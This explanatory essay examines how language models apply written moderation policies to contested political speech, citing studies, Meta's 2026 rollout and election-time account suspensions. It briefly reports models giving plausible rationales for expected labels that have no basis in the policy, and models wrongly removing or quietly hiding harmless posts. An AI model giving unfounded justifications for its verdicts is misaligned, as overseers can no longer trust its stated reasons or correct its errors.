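# Can language models apply written content policies consistently to contested political speech?

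## How a written policy becomes a model's verdict, and what consistency means

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform keeps up, restricts or removes. Platforms write long rules for these decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the rules of the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 in those of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Until recently, people applied such rules with the help of software trained to imitate their decisions. Some platforms now give the rules themselves to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to respond to written instructions. These platforms then act on the model's verdict about each post.

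Contested political speech, meaning political posts on which informed people applying the same rules disagree, is a hard test of this arrangement. There is often no agreed right answer to check a verdict against, so critics and platforms tend to ask for consistency instead. Consistency can mean several properties, and a system can have one without another.

### Two pipelines

In the older pipeline, policy staff write guidelines, human annotators label posts according to them, and engineers use the labelled posts to train a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its output matches the annotators' labels. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it. It infers the boundary between safe and unsafe posts from what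 the posts labelled unsafe have in common.

OpenAI still offers a classifier of this kind. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 fixed categories, and the classifier returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each. One category is hate, including hate based on nationality. A platform that wanted to ban contempt for foreigners while allowing calls for deportation could change the score at which it acts, but it could not add that distinction to the classifier.

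Changing the rules in this pipeline is slow. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe the labelling process at Meta. Policy makers label a few hundred examples, training the expert reviewers takes a couple of months, and the reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week. Reaching a few thousand good labels usually takes several more months. According to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), collecting data, labelling it and retraining after a policy change takes weeks. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, point out that relabelling past data after a revision is often impractical, so a classifier can go on learning from decisions made under rules that no longer apply.

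Palla and colleagues at Spotify named the newer arrangement policy-as-prompt. The platform puts its written rules in the model's prompt, the text the model receives as input, and the model judges each post against them. To change a rule, the platform edits the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. They take a policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that running a reasoning model on every post takes a lot of time and computing power.

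The switch also has a less obvious drawback. A large labelled dataset contains thousands of separate human readings of the policy, and individual mistakes partly cancel out. Under policy-as-prompt, a single text has to express the policy's whole intent. When a verdict is wrong, as Palla and colleagues observe, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the policy's wording, in the model's interpretation or in how the two interact. Disagreement over contested posts probably also becomes harder to notice. Annotators who disagree leave conflicting labels that someone can find and discuss, whereas a model can return a firm verdict without any two people having compared their readings of the post.

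### One decision, step by step

Liu and colleagues set the decision out formally. The platform joins three texts end to end: an instruction I, which describes the task and the form of the answer; the policy P; and the post, or content, C. In plain notation:

q = I + P + C

p = Pr(violation | q)

flag the post if p ≥ t, otherwise leave it up

Here q is the finished prompt, p is the probability the model assigns to the answer "violation", and t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Engineers choose t by testing values on a validation set, a sample of posts with known labels, until the results meet a target, such as nine in ten flags being correct. Whether a flagged post is removed, shown to fewer people, or sent to a human reviewer is a separate choice.

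A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) has each model answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it, then calculates p by dividing the probability of A by the sum of the probabilities of A and B. If A has 0.45 and B has 0.30, p is 0.6. The post is then flagged with a threshold of 0.5 but stays up with a threshold of 0.7, although the model, the policy and the post are the same. The threshold is therefore part of the rule being applied, even if it isn't in the published rules.

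Adjusting the threshold is less useful for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model reaches the answer token, so p bunches near 0 and 1. Moving the threshold t then changes few verdicts, and a p of 0.99 is poor evidence that the post was an easy one. Liu and colleagues deal with this by running the model several times on the same prompt and averaging p over the different chains of reasoning; on one of their tasks, the benefit levelled off after about four runs. Some commercial models hide the token probabilities. Hu could obtain only a verdict and the model's own confidence rating from one of them, gpt-5.4-mini. A platform using such a model has no t to set unless it trusts the self-rating.

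### A rule and a post

Suppose a platform has this rule: "Do not call for the exclusion of people because of their national origin. You may criticise immigration policy." A user posts, "Send them all back."

Whether the post breaks the rule depends on facts that neither the post nor the rule supplies, above all who "they" are. If the post replies to a story about arrivals from one named country, the demand appears to be based on national origin. If the story is about people whose asylum claims have failed, the demand may be based on legal status, which the rule does not mention. "They" may not refer to people at all. A demand for mass removal is also both a call to exclude people and a common way of attacking a government's immigration policy, and the rule does not establish whether the ban or the permission takes priority. Finally, the user may be quoting a politician to condemn him. The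 thread would often settle these points, but when the prompt contains only the post, the model's verdict depends on assumptions about them. Majumdar and colleagues tested models on single posts and list the missing conversation among their study's limitations.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy has a rule much like the invented one. It bans calls for exclusion based on national origin but allows criticism of immigration policies. It protects immigrants as a group only from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons to vermin or claims that they are violent criminals. So "Send them all back" appears to break Meta's rule if "them" means Mexicans, but not if it means migrants. In the policy's preamble, however, Meta makes this distinction less clear by acknowledging that people call for exclusion when they discuss immigration and saying it aims to leave room for such speech.

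When the facts are unclear, the verdict depends on a default. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, considered such a default in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025). A German post said people should stop coming because the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta's ban on calling immigrants sexual predators does not apply when a post targets less than half of the group, and unpublished guidance told moderators to leave a post up if they could not tell how much of the group it targeted. Meta left this post up. A majority of the Board read the phrase, which had no "some" in front of it, as a claim about immigrants in general and ordered Meta to remove the post. A minority applied the same rule to the same words and found no violation. The majority also asked Meta to reverse the default, so that moderators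 would treat an unqualified statement as an attack on the whole group.

A default of this kind determines the verdict on every ambiguous post. If the prompt contains only the public rules, the model still has to reach a verdict, and the way it usually rules in unclear cases becomes the default without anyone having chosen it.

### Counting errors

The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that a system wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "violation" and the F1 for "allowed", so both verdicts count equally even if one is rare. All of these measures require a correct label for each post, but the correct label for contested speech is in doubt.

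Plain accuracy is misleading when the base rate, the share of posts in a group that break the rule, is low. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random from Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe under Bluesky's rules. A model that allowed every post would agree with those judgements 97.3% of the time, but its recall would be zero and its macro-F1 about 0.49. Bluesky's own moderation system flagged no safe posts in this sample (precision 1.00) but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. The best model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 3.5, caught 67% with a precision of 0.55, so nearly half of the posts it flagged were ones the human annotators judged safe. Choosing between the two systems requires judging how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed violation.

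Error counts also show whether a system flags too much or too little. Hu tested models on a set in which about half the items were harmless. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small models from 2024 that few platforms would pick today. Still, two platforms with the same policy, each using one of these models, would have enforced it in nearly opposite ways.

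### Five things people call consistency

| Property | What differs between the two judgements | With the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing: same model, prompt and post | "Send them all back", submitted twice |
| Wording stability | The phrasing of the policy, with its meaning unchanged | "Do not call for the exclusion of people…" becomes "We remove calls to exclude people…" |
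| Like-case parity | The political side involved in the post | "Labour is right. Send them all back" and "The Conservatives are right. Send them all back" |
| Agreement with people | Who judges the post | A trained moderator and the model |
| Stability across versions | The model, after an update or replacement | Last month's model and this month's |

The verdict should stay the same in every row. The flip rate is the share of posts whose verdict changes. The two posts in the parity row are a matched pair, meaning they are identical except for one political detail. Version drift is the change in verdicts when the platform updates or replaces its model but leaves the policy unchanged.

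Repeatability is the easiest of these to achieve, because it depends largely on settings. When a model always picks the most probable token, its verdicts barely change. Across Hu's repeated runs with three random seeds, the error rates had a standard deviation of at most 0.012. When the software instead draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, verdicts on some posts vary between runs. Liu and colleagues sampled six answers per example from Qwen3 8B, at several levels of randomness, and the answers conflicted on 61 of 677 examples. Fixing the settings would hide those conflicts, but the examples would still be just as unclear.

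Agreement with human moderators and parity between parties can conflict. If a platform's moderators are harder on one party than on the other, a model that copies them faithfully will score well on agreement and badly on parity. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Two models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Majumdar and colleagues had two models label a crude post insulting Christ. Both labeled it unsafe, but Gemma 4 classed it as intolerance because of its target, while Qwen 3.5 classed it as rudeness because of its language. If Bluesky dropped its rule on intolerance and each model followed the reason it had given, only Qwen 3.5 would still label the post unsafe.

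### Policy responsiveness

That possibility points to a sixth property, policy responsiveness, which means that verdicts change when, and only when, the rule that governs the post changes. The model that allows every post shows why the other five properties are not enough. It gives the same answer every time, under any phrasing of the policy and for every party. Replacing it with a newer model that also allows everything causes no drift. On a random sample of Bluesky posts, it agrees with people 97% of the time. Yet it applies no policy, because "Send them all back" would stay up even if the platform deleted its rule on exclusion or banned every mention of immigration. A more realistic failure is a model that removes the post because it resembles hate speech in the training data, regardless of what the supplied rule allows.

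Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this directly. They took examples that broke a known rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained to apply supplied policies, switched correctly in 36%. These are small models, and the test covers only one direction, so a model that allowed everything would also answer "safe" once the rule was gone. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a fuller set of edits, used to produce training data. Some narrow a rule so that a banned example becomes acceptable, some widen it so that an acceptable example becomes banned, and some should leave the verdict unchanged.

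Larger models also have trouble applying policies supplied in the prompt. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier language models and five configurable guard models and found them far from reliable at this, especially when one rule depends on another or the policy defines a new concept. The running example contains a mild form of such dependence, since its ban is followed by a permission that limits it.

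Training can help models apply a written policy, at least where the rules are clear. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the same posts labelled under conflicting policies, so that it could not get the right answers from a general sense of what looks hateful. They then tested it on new posts and policies, scoring each verdict against the policy supplied. The model reached an F1 of 91% on hate speech, compared with 87% for the much larger GPT-4o, but only 73% on harassment. The method requires policies so explicit that independent readers nearly always reach the same label, with an F1 between them of at least 0.9, a condition that contested political speech fails almost by definition.

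Responsiveness also has to be measured together with wording stability, because the edits that test them can look alike. Replacing "because of their national origin" with "because of the country they come from" in a policy should not change the verdict on "Send them all back". Replacing it with "because of their immigration status" may require the opposite verdict if the post is about failed asylum seekers. A model that ignores small edits will pass the stability test but fail the responsiveness test.

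## The case for models, and what Meta's use of them shows

In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* proposed handing much of the moderator's work to GPT-4, then the company's strongest language model. Under the proposal, policy experts write a rule, then choose and label a small set of example posts. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same posts without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguous wording in the rule and rewrite it. They repeat the comparison until they are satisfied with the rule. The platform can then use GPT-4 to judge posts directly, or use its labels to train a smaller and cheaper classifier. OpenAI expected this process to shorten a policy change from months to hours.

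Suppose an expert runs the loop on the rule against calls for exclusion. She has labelled "Send them all back" as allowed when it replies to a story about failed asylum claims, but GPT-4 flags it. She adds a line permitting calls to remove people because of their legal status, and on the next run the labels match. The extra line also helps human moderators. But the loop needs an expert label to match. If two experts disagree about the post, revising the rule builds one expert's view into it, and GPT-4's later agreement isn't independent evidence for that view.

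In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 labelled content about as well as moderators with light training, and experienced, well-trained moderators did better than both. OpenAI also warned that models can pick up biases in training and said people should keep checking their output. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the ranking is outdated, but the argument behind the proposal has hardly changed.

### One reader instead of thousands

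The argument starts from the weaknesses of human reviewers. A large platform relies on thousands of them, many employed by contractors, who learned the rules at different times and don't always agree with one another. OpenAI pointed out that some moderators take longer than others to absorb a policy change, so for a while some apply the old rules while others apply the new ones. With a model, every decision made after the platform edits the prompt is based on the new text.

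A model also receives the whole policy with every post, while few people could keep Meta's 26,000 words in mind through a shift. A reviewer who has looked at abuse for seven hours may judge the next post differently from the first, whereas a model uses the same weights and policy text all day. Supporters add that people don't have to read the posts a model reviews, which matters when the material is violent or sexual.

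The strongest argument for using models on contested speech is that a platform can rerun them. It can apply today's rule to last month's posts and count the verdicts that change. It can also submit matched pairs, such as the same attack aimed at each of two parties. Human reviewers would soon notice what the pairs were for, and having thousands of them judge the same pairs would be slow and expensive. The check is cheap with a model, and it works even when nobody can agree on the right verdict, because it only tests whether two verdicts match.

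Each of these advantages needs a qualification. Having the policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the relevant rule decides the verdict, as the tests that deleted a rule showed. Uniformity can also spread mistakes. If a platform's only model misclassifies a party's slogan as a threat, every post with the slogan comes down the same afternoon, whereas one human reviewer making that mistake would remove only a few. And only someone with access to the model and the full prompt can run it again, which for most platforms means the platform alone.

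### Training a model to apply the rules it receives

A general-purpose model can apply a policy because its developers trained it to follow instructions of all kinds. Some developers now train models specifically to apply policies. OpenAI built the gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, from its openly downloadable gpt-oss models. It used reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards a model's good answers and training adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. OpenAI rewarded the models for reaching the verdict that human experts had reached under the supplied policy.

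OpenAI tested the result by supplying several policies at once with each text. A model scored a point only if its verdict was right under all of them. The larger safeguard model did so for about 46% of texts and the smaller one for about 44%, slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. This scoring is strict enough that a model that got each of five policies right 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. But the strictness is relevant to real moderation, because a real rulebook has many policies in force at once, and a false positive under any one of them is enough to take down a permitted post.

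Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, focused on responsiveness by training the model on conflicting policies. CoPE has only about 9 billion weights, yet it narrowly outperformed GPT-4o on hate speech. This suggests that practice in applying varied rules can matter more than size, at least when the rules are as explicit as Zentropi's.

Meta's researchers have described their own method in more detail. Liu and colleagues have a model answer the same prompt many times, with a different chain of reasoning each time, and compare the answers with one another. Each answer i receives a reward R, and its "advantage" A determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it:

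A(i) = (R(i) − average R) / standard deviation of R

If two of eight answers match the expert label, those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post. The model therefore learns the most from posts on which its answers conflict. Trained on only the 61 examples where its answers had conflicted, Qwen3 8B reached an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 when trained on all 677.

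The method needs few labelled examples, which supports the claim about speed. To compare it with plain imitation of labelled examples, the researchers trained models with the method on 661 examples for one task and 200 for another, about as many as Meta's policy makers label themselves before they start training reviewers. These models often matched or beat models that had learned by imitation from tens of thousands of labels. A platform could therefore train a specialised model for a new rule without first taking months to label a large set of examples.

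It also makes each label more influential. A program can check a mathematical answer, and a compiler rejects broken code. Liu and colleagues note that moderation has no "safety compiler", so the reward depends on an expert's decision. If experts disagree about a post on immigration, training will push the model firmly towards whichever label the data contains. The posts on which the model contradicts itself probably include many that people disagree about, though the study did not check this.

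The study's other main finding concerns the reasons a model gives. When the researchers rewarded only the final verdict, the model's explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50 and were often empty. When they first trained the model to imitate worked examples, its explanations stayed long and orderly, but it tended to produce plausible arguments for the expected label that had no basis in the policy. This weakens the claim that models are easy to audit. Moderators' stated reasons can also be afterthoughts, but nobody proposes to audit a whole platform by reading them.

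Liu and colleagues responded by splitting the reward into four equal parts: the correct verdict, the right format, a suitable length, and a second model's score for the reasoning, judged against a checklist. On one task this raised Qwen3 8B's F1 from 0.49 to 0.61 and its precision from 0.43 to 0.54. The same model reached 0.87 on that task in another experiment, so the gain is more informative than the scores themselves. Liu and colleagues say their recipe can surpass average human performance and approach expert accuracy, but they give no human scores for the three tasks in the main text.

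It doesn't name the tasks either. One example question is whether the reasoning correctly compares two profile pictures, and another is whether the content includes a web link, which suggests impersonation or spam more than political argument. The sample prompt also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. That context could show who "them" refers to in "Send them all back". It could also reveal the user's party, so a platform testing whether the model treats like cases alike would then have to vary the profile as well as the post.

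### Meta hands over the reviewing

Meta has since used models of this general kind on a very large scale. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes the company as saying in 2025 that language models were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (March 2026), Meta announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Meta didn't specify the systems in the announcement, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes them as tools built on large language models.

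Meta argued for consistency in much the same terms as OpenAI had. It said AI would help it apply human judgement "more consistently across billions of pieces of content". The systems would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta's earlier coverage was around 80 languages. Meta promised to deploy each system only after seeing it consistently outperform current methods. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%.

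All the tests Meta described concern fraud, impersonation, stolen accounts or sexual solicitation. People may dispute individual cases, but seldom along party lines. A system could be excellent at spotting fake sporting-goods shops and still judge posts about deportation inconsistently. Meta also said it was testing each system to protect against bias and ensure consistency, but its announcement included no results from those tests.

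The handover then went faster than "the next few years" had suggested. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises a Financial Times report of June 2026, language models had already taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of the year. The half excludes the many moderation decisions that older software was already making. The Financial Times's sources put the savings at billions of dollars a year and called them the main motive. Meta denied this and said the aim was quality.

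Meta's models were also trained on past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals, so the system mixes the two pipelines. Such a model may apply the written policy it is given, the reviewers' habits, or some blend of the two, and a user can't tell which. If those habits were politically uneven, the model's decisions could be too, even under a neutral policy.

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

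Meta's main evidence is two figures it gave the Guardian in November 2026, in a statement quoted at length in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta said that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. If the figures are right, the models reduced both wrongful enforcement and missed violations. That is harder than reducing only one, since a system can easily make fewer errors of one kind by accepting more of the other.

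The figures are older than the phrase "latest tests" implies. The Financial Times reported the same two figures in June, and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* attributes them to tests since March. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesman repeated them in July. By June, Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta's November statement doesn't make clear whether the new model scored exactly the same or the figures rest partly on tests of the old one.

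What counts as a mistake is also unclear. If human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly, a model that finds 10% more violations removes 990 posts rightly. If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to the number of wrongful removals, these fall from 100 to 87. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, the share falls from 10% to 8.7%, but the model still removes about 94 permitted posts because it removes more posts overall. The phrase could also cover missed violations. The public figures fit any of these readings, and they don't include the number of mistakes the human reviewers made.

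An average over all content is even weaker evidence about political speech. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 50 of them on political posts, and a model makes 870 on the same content, 100 of them on political posts. In this hypothetical case, the model cuts total mistakes by 13% but doubles those on political posts. Meta's figures can't rule this pattern out. They also don't show whether errors fall equally on political sides or who decided the right answers. If Meta tested only on posts whose labels its experts agreed on, it left out contested speech. If one expert's label settled the disputed posts, some of the "mistakes" are disagreements with that expert.

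Meta publishes another error figure, with a very different denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. On 200 billion pieces, 0.1% would be 200 million. Most posts are in no danger of removal, so dividing by all of them gives a small number almost regardless of how the system treats borderline posts. The summary doesn't give the share of removals that are wrong, which would be more useful to a user whose post has just been removed.

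The same report, which covers late 2025, before the main rollout, says that a bug caused wrongful removals to more than double for a very brief period. Conventional software faults can thus produce large numbers of errors even when no model misreads a post. The report also says that Meta has begun using AI to help measure how much violating content is on its platforms and will use those measurements in its next reports. If the measuring model makes the same mistakes as the enforcing model, the measurements won't reveal them.

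### The restrictions of autumn 2026

The first big elections under the new systems were in the autumn, in Brazil and then in the United States. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes complaints from President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, the American protest movement No Kings and a candidate for the US Senate. Critics cited all three as evidence against AI moderation. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time, but "automation" includes much more than a language model checking a post against a policy.

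The clearest case is Meta's suspension of the No Kings coalition's Instagram account on 17 October, during a national day of protest against President Trump that was also meant to encourage early voting. Meta suspended the account at about 1:30 in the afternoon. It stayed offline for roughly 90 minutes, and organisers could not post until after five, according to Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone first said that posting, sharing or commenting at very high frequency could trigger automated systems. The next day he instead said that someone had used a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid bursts. He apologised and said the requests "resembled automated bot traffic", in a statement quoted by Torff (2026), in *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings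 Instagram Suspension*.

According to this explanation, a language model visited the Instagram account, and a security system suspended the account because of the pattern of requests, without applying any policy on speech. Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) likewise reports that "reading" activity set off a security system. The coalition also said it had received reports that posts about No Kings and early voting were inaccessible or restricted across Meta's platforms. If those reports were accurate, a security block on one account would not explain them.

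Ten days later Meta suspended Latinos Con Angie, an Instagram page run by Angie Nixon's campaign, during a rally from which her staff were posting live. Nixon was the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes the notice, which said that the account or activity on it broke the rules on "account integrity". The page came back within about an hour, and by 29 October Meta had not publicly explained the suspension (McMorris, 2026, *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page*). By 3 November the company had attributed it to automated error, according to Wallace. The notice cites a rule about accounts and does not identify any post, which is consistent with a system that looks for suspicious behaviour, but a language model could have made the decision.

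The Brazilian case is harder to interpret because the complaint combined several problems. Luiz (2026) reports in *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno* that Meta restricted the advertising account of Lula's campaign in late September, ten days before the first round of the presidential election. The campaign later told the electoral court that Meta had also limited the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also complained about automatic translation, which had turned a Portuguese comment calling his opponent Flávio Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president". The mistranslation may well be a language model's error, but it is not a moderation decision.

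Meta denied any political bias. It pointed to two worldwide faults, one that froze view counts on Instagram videos in more than 100 countries and one that disrupted an advertising tool for a day. It attributed other problems to anti-fraud measures and compliance with regulations (Savarese, 2026, *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*). But the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

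| Case | What Meta restricted | Meta's explanation | Did a language model judge a post against a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lula's campaign | An advertising account and, according to the campaign, the sharing of some posts | Technical faults, anti-fraud measures, regulatory compliance | Not established |
| No Kings | An Instagram account | A security system mistook an AI tool's rapid reading for a bot | No, if Meta's second explanation is right |
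| Angie Nixon | A campaign's Instagram page | Automated error | Not established; the notice cites "account integrity" |

None of the three cases is a confirmed example of a language model misapplying a written policy to political speech. Earlier complaints are similarly uncertain. In July the New York Times described users who had lost accounts, including a couple in Portugal whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. Constantin reports that Meta blamed its older tools for all five bans the newspaper raised. If that's right, those bans don't count against the new models and may even be a reason to replace the old tools faster. But only Meta can say which system acted, and it changed its explanation overnight after No Kings.

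The Oversight Board has run into the same lack of information. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Board member Michael McConnell, who called account removals "not only inexplicable: unexplained". He added that users often can't appeal, or find the appeals process opaque or impractical.

Brazil's electoral prosecutors went further, arguing that the errors differed by candidate and that this undermined Meta's technical explanation. Errors can differ by candidate without anyone intending it. A fault in an advertising tool will do more harm to the campaign that uses it more, and two campaigns that post different material will set off different filters. But Meta's answer, that its problems were technical and not partisan, is about motive. A filter that nobody designed to favour either side can still restrict one more than the other for the same conduct,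 which would be a failure of like-case parity.

### Staff accounts and takedown counts

Some staff do blame the language models. According to The Decoder, one insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly hide them from other users, and that the fast rollout has too little oversight. Critics inside the company also said that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, a claim Meta rejected. In November, employees told the Guardian that the AI systems handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts they should have left up. Some teams had shrunk by half, and one employee said that when they tried to contact colleagues about a problem, those colleagues' teams no longer existed.

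These people are closer to the systems than any outside researcher. They are also anonymous, and many of them have seen colleagues lose their jobs to the change they are describing. They give no error counts, so their accounts are compatible with Meta's averages, because models could make fewer mistakes overall and still make more on posts in Turkish, or on satire. The staff cuts could also make moderation worse even if a model makes the same mistakes as before, because fewer people are left to correct them.

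A count from outside Meta is consistent with the staff accounts. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the 2025 monthly rate. The switch to language models is one possible explanation for the increase.

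The count could also have risen for other reasons. A group's records grow when more people hear of it, and takedowns attract more attention in an election year. Meta announced the rollout only in March, so the 2026 count includes more than two months from before then. The totals don't separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones, or the new models from older tools. They also cover whole accounts, whereas policy-as-prompt is used to judge individual posts. Nobody can turn 657 into an error rate without knowing how many comparable accounts existed, or how many the group was following. Meta's percentages and Repro Uncensored's counts may both be accurate, because they measure different things.

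Meta told the Guardian that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules, called claims of politically motivated enforcement "baseless", and noted that users can appeal. But identical rules can still be applied differently. Appeals help individual users, but an hour offline during a rally is over before most appeals could succeed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in October that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. Wallace reports that the institute called reliance on such systems during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

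The Brazilian court came closest to obtaining the missing evidence. On 15 October it ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally, with a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day of non-compliance. Prosecutors said the court's rulings also required Meta to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate, and that Meta had not fully done so. Savarese (2026) reports in *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* that Meta did agree to have a person review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Those reviews should have left a record of how many restrictions each campaign received and how many a person reversed. The record would cover only advertising accounts, not ordinary posts, but it would allow the two campaigns' error rates to be compared.

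## The case that written rules leave the hard cases to the model

Critics of policy-as-prompt also argue that the words of a policy do not settle contested posts. Because the model must still return a verdict, they say, it relies on what it learned in training and then cites the rule. The result looks like rule-following, but the same rule would have supported the opposite verdict equally well. Better records would show how often a platform's system makes mistakes, but they would not resolve this objection.

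### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why rules cannot decide every case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that general words have an "open texture". They plainly cover some cases and plainly exclude others, but they cannot by themselves decide the cases in between. His best-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule bans cars, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it also bans bicycles or toy cars.

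Hart traced the problem to the limits of human rule-makers, who cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Rules of interpretation don't remove the difficulty, because they use general words too. Someone therefore has to choose, and Hart thought judges in such cases were partly making law.

The rule in the running example bans calls to exclude people "because of their national origin" but permits criticism of immigration policy. It clearly bans "Throw every Pole out of Britain" and permits "Visa fees are too high." Suppose a user writes "Send them all back" about migrants from one country, whose government refuses to take back people whose asylum claims failed. The user adds that nobody from that country should get a visa until its government agrees to take them back.

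The demand singles people out by nationality, but it is also an immigration policy of a kind that governments sometimes adopt. The rule's phrase "because of" could refer to how the user picks out these people or to why the user wants them gone. Showing the model the whole thread would not help, because no fact is missing. Whoever wrote the rule probably had abuse in mind and never considered visa sanctions. The platform could add a line permitting "lawful visa restrictions", but then someone would have to decide whether "lawful" covers a restriction that parliament has not yet passed.

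Hart's account also limits the objection, because he rejected the idea that rules never bind anyone and thought most cases were plain. A model could therefore apply a policy correctly to nearly every post and still have only its training to rely on for the rest. Nobody has given a language model the authority that a judge has to fill such gaps, and the company that trained it may have no connection with the platform's users.

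### One instruction among several

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe two ways policy-as-prompt makes this worse. One is the policy's place in the prompt. Commercial models receive instructions in layers, and developers train them to put the developer's instructions first, then those of businesses that build on the model, then the end user's. A platform's policy is in one of the lower layers, so the model should follow it only where it is compatible with the layers above. They argue that a platform that seems to be writing a hard rule is therefore "adding one instruction to a possibly unaligned hierarchy".

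A developer might instruct its model to discourage hostility towards migrants, while a platform using that model allows harsh language about migration. The platform's rule allows either verdict on "Send them all back", so the developer's instruction could determine the verdict without appearing in the platform's rules. Neumann and colleagues offer no experiment showing that this happens in moderation, and labelling a post as permitted is different from endorsing it. A platform that runs an openly downloadable model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, on its own machines controls all the written instructions, but any preferences built in by training remain in the model's weights.

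Their other argument is that the model misses the deliberation behind the guidelines. On a large platform, policy specialists draft guidelines, try them out with moderators and outside experts, and revise them. The people involved come to understand what the guidelines are for, but the text, which is all the model receives, records only part of that understanding.

Communities run by volunteers may lose more. Members who stop applying the rules also stop learning where the rules fail. The community may start rewriting its rules in terms the model handles well, so the technology begins to shape the community's norms. Some moderators may also keep the prompt secret to stop users from evading it. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation.

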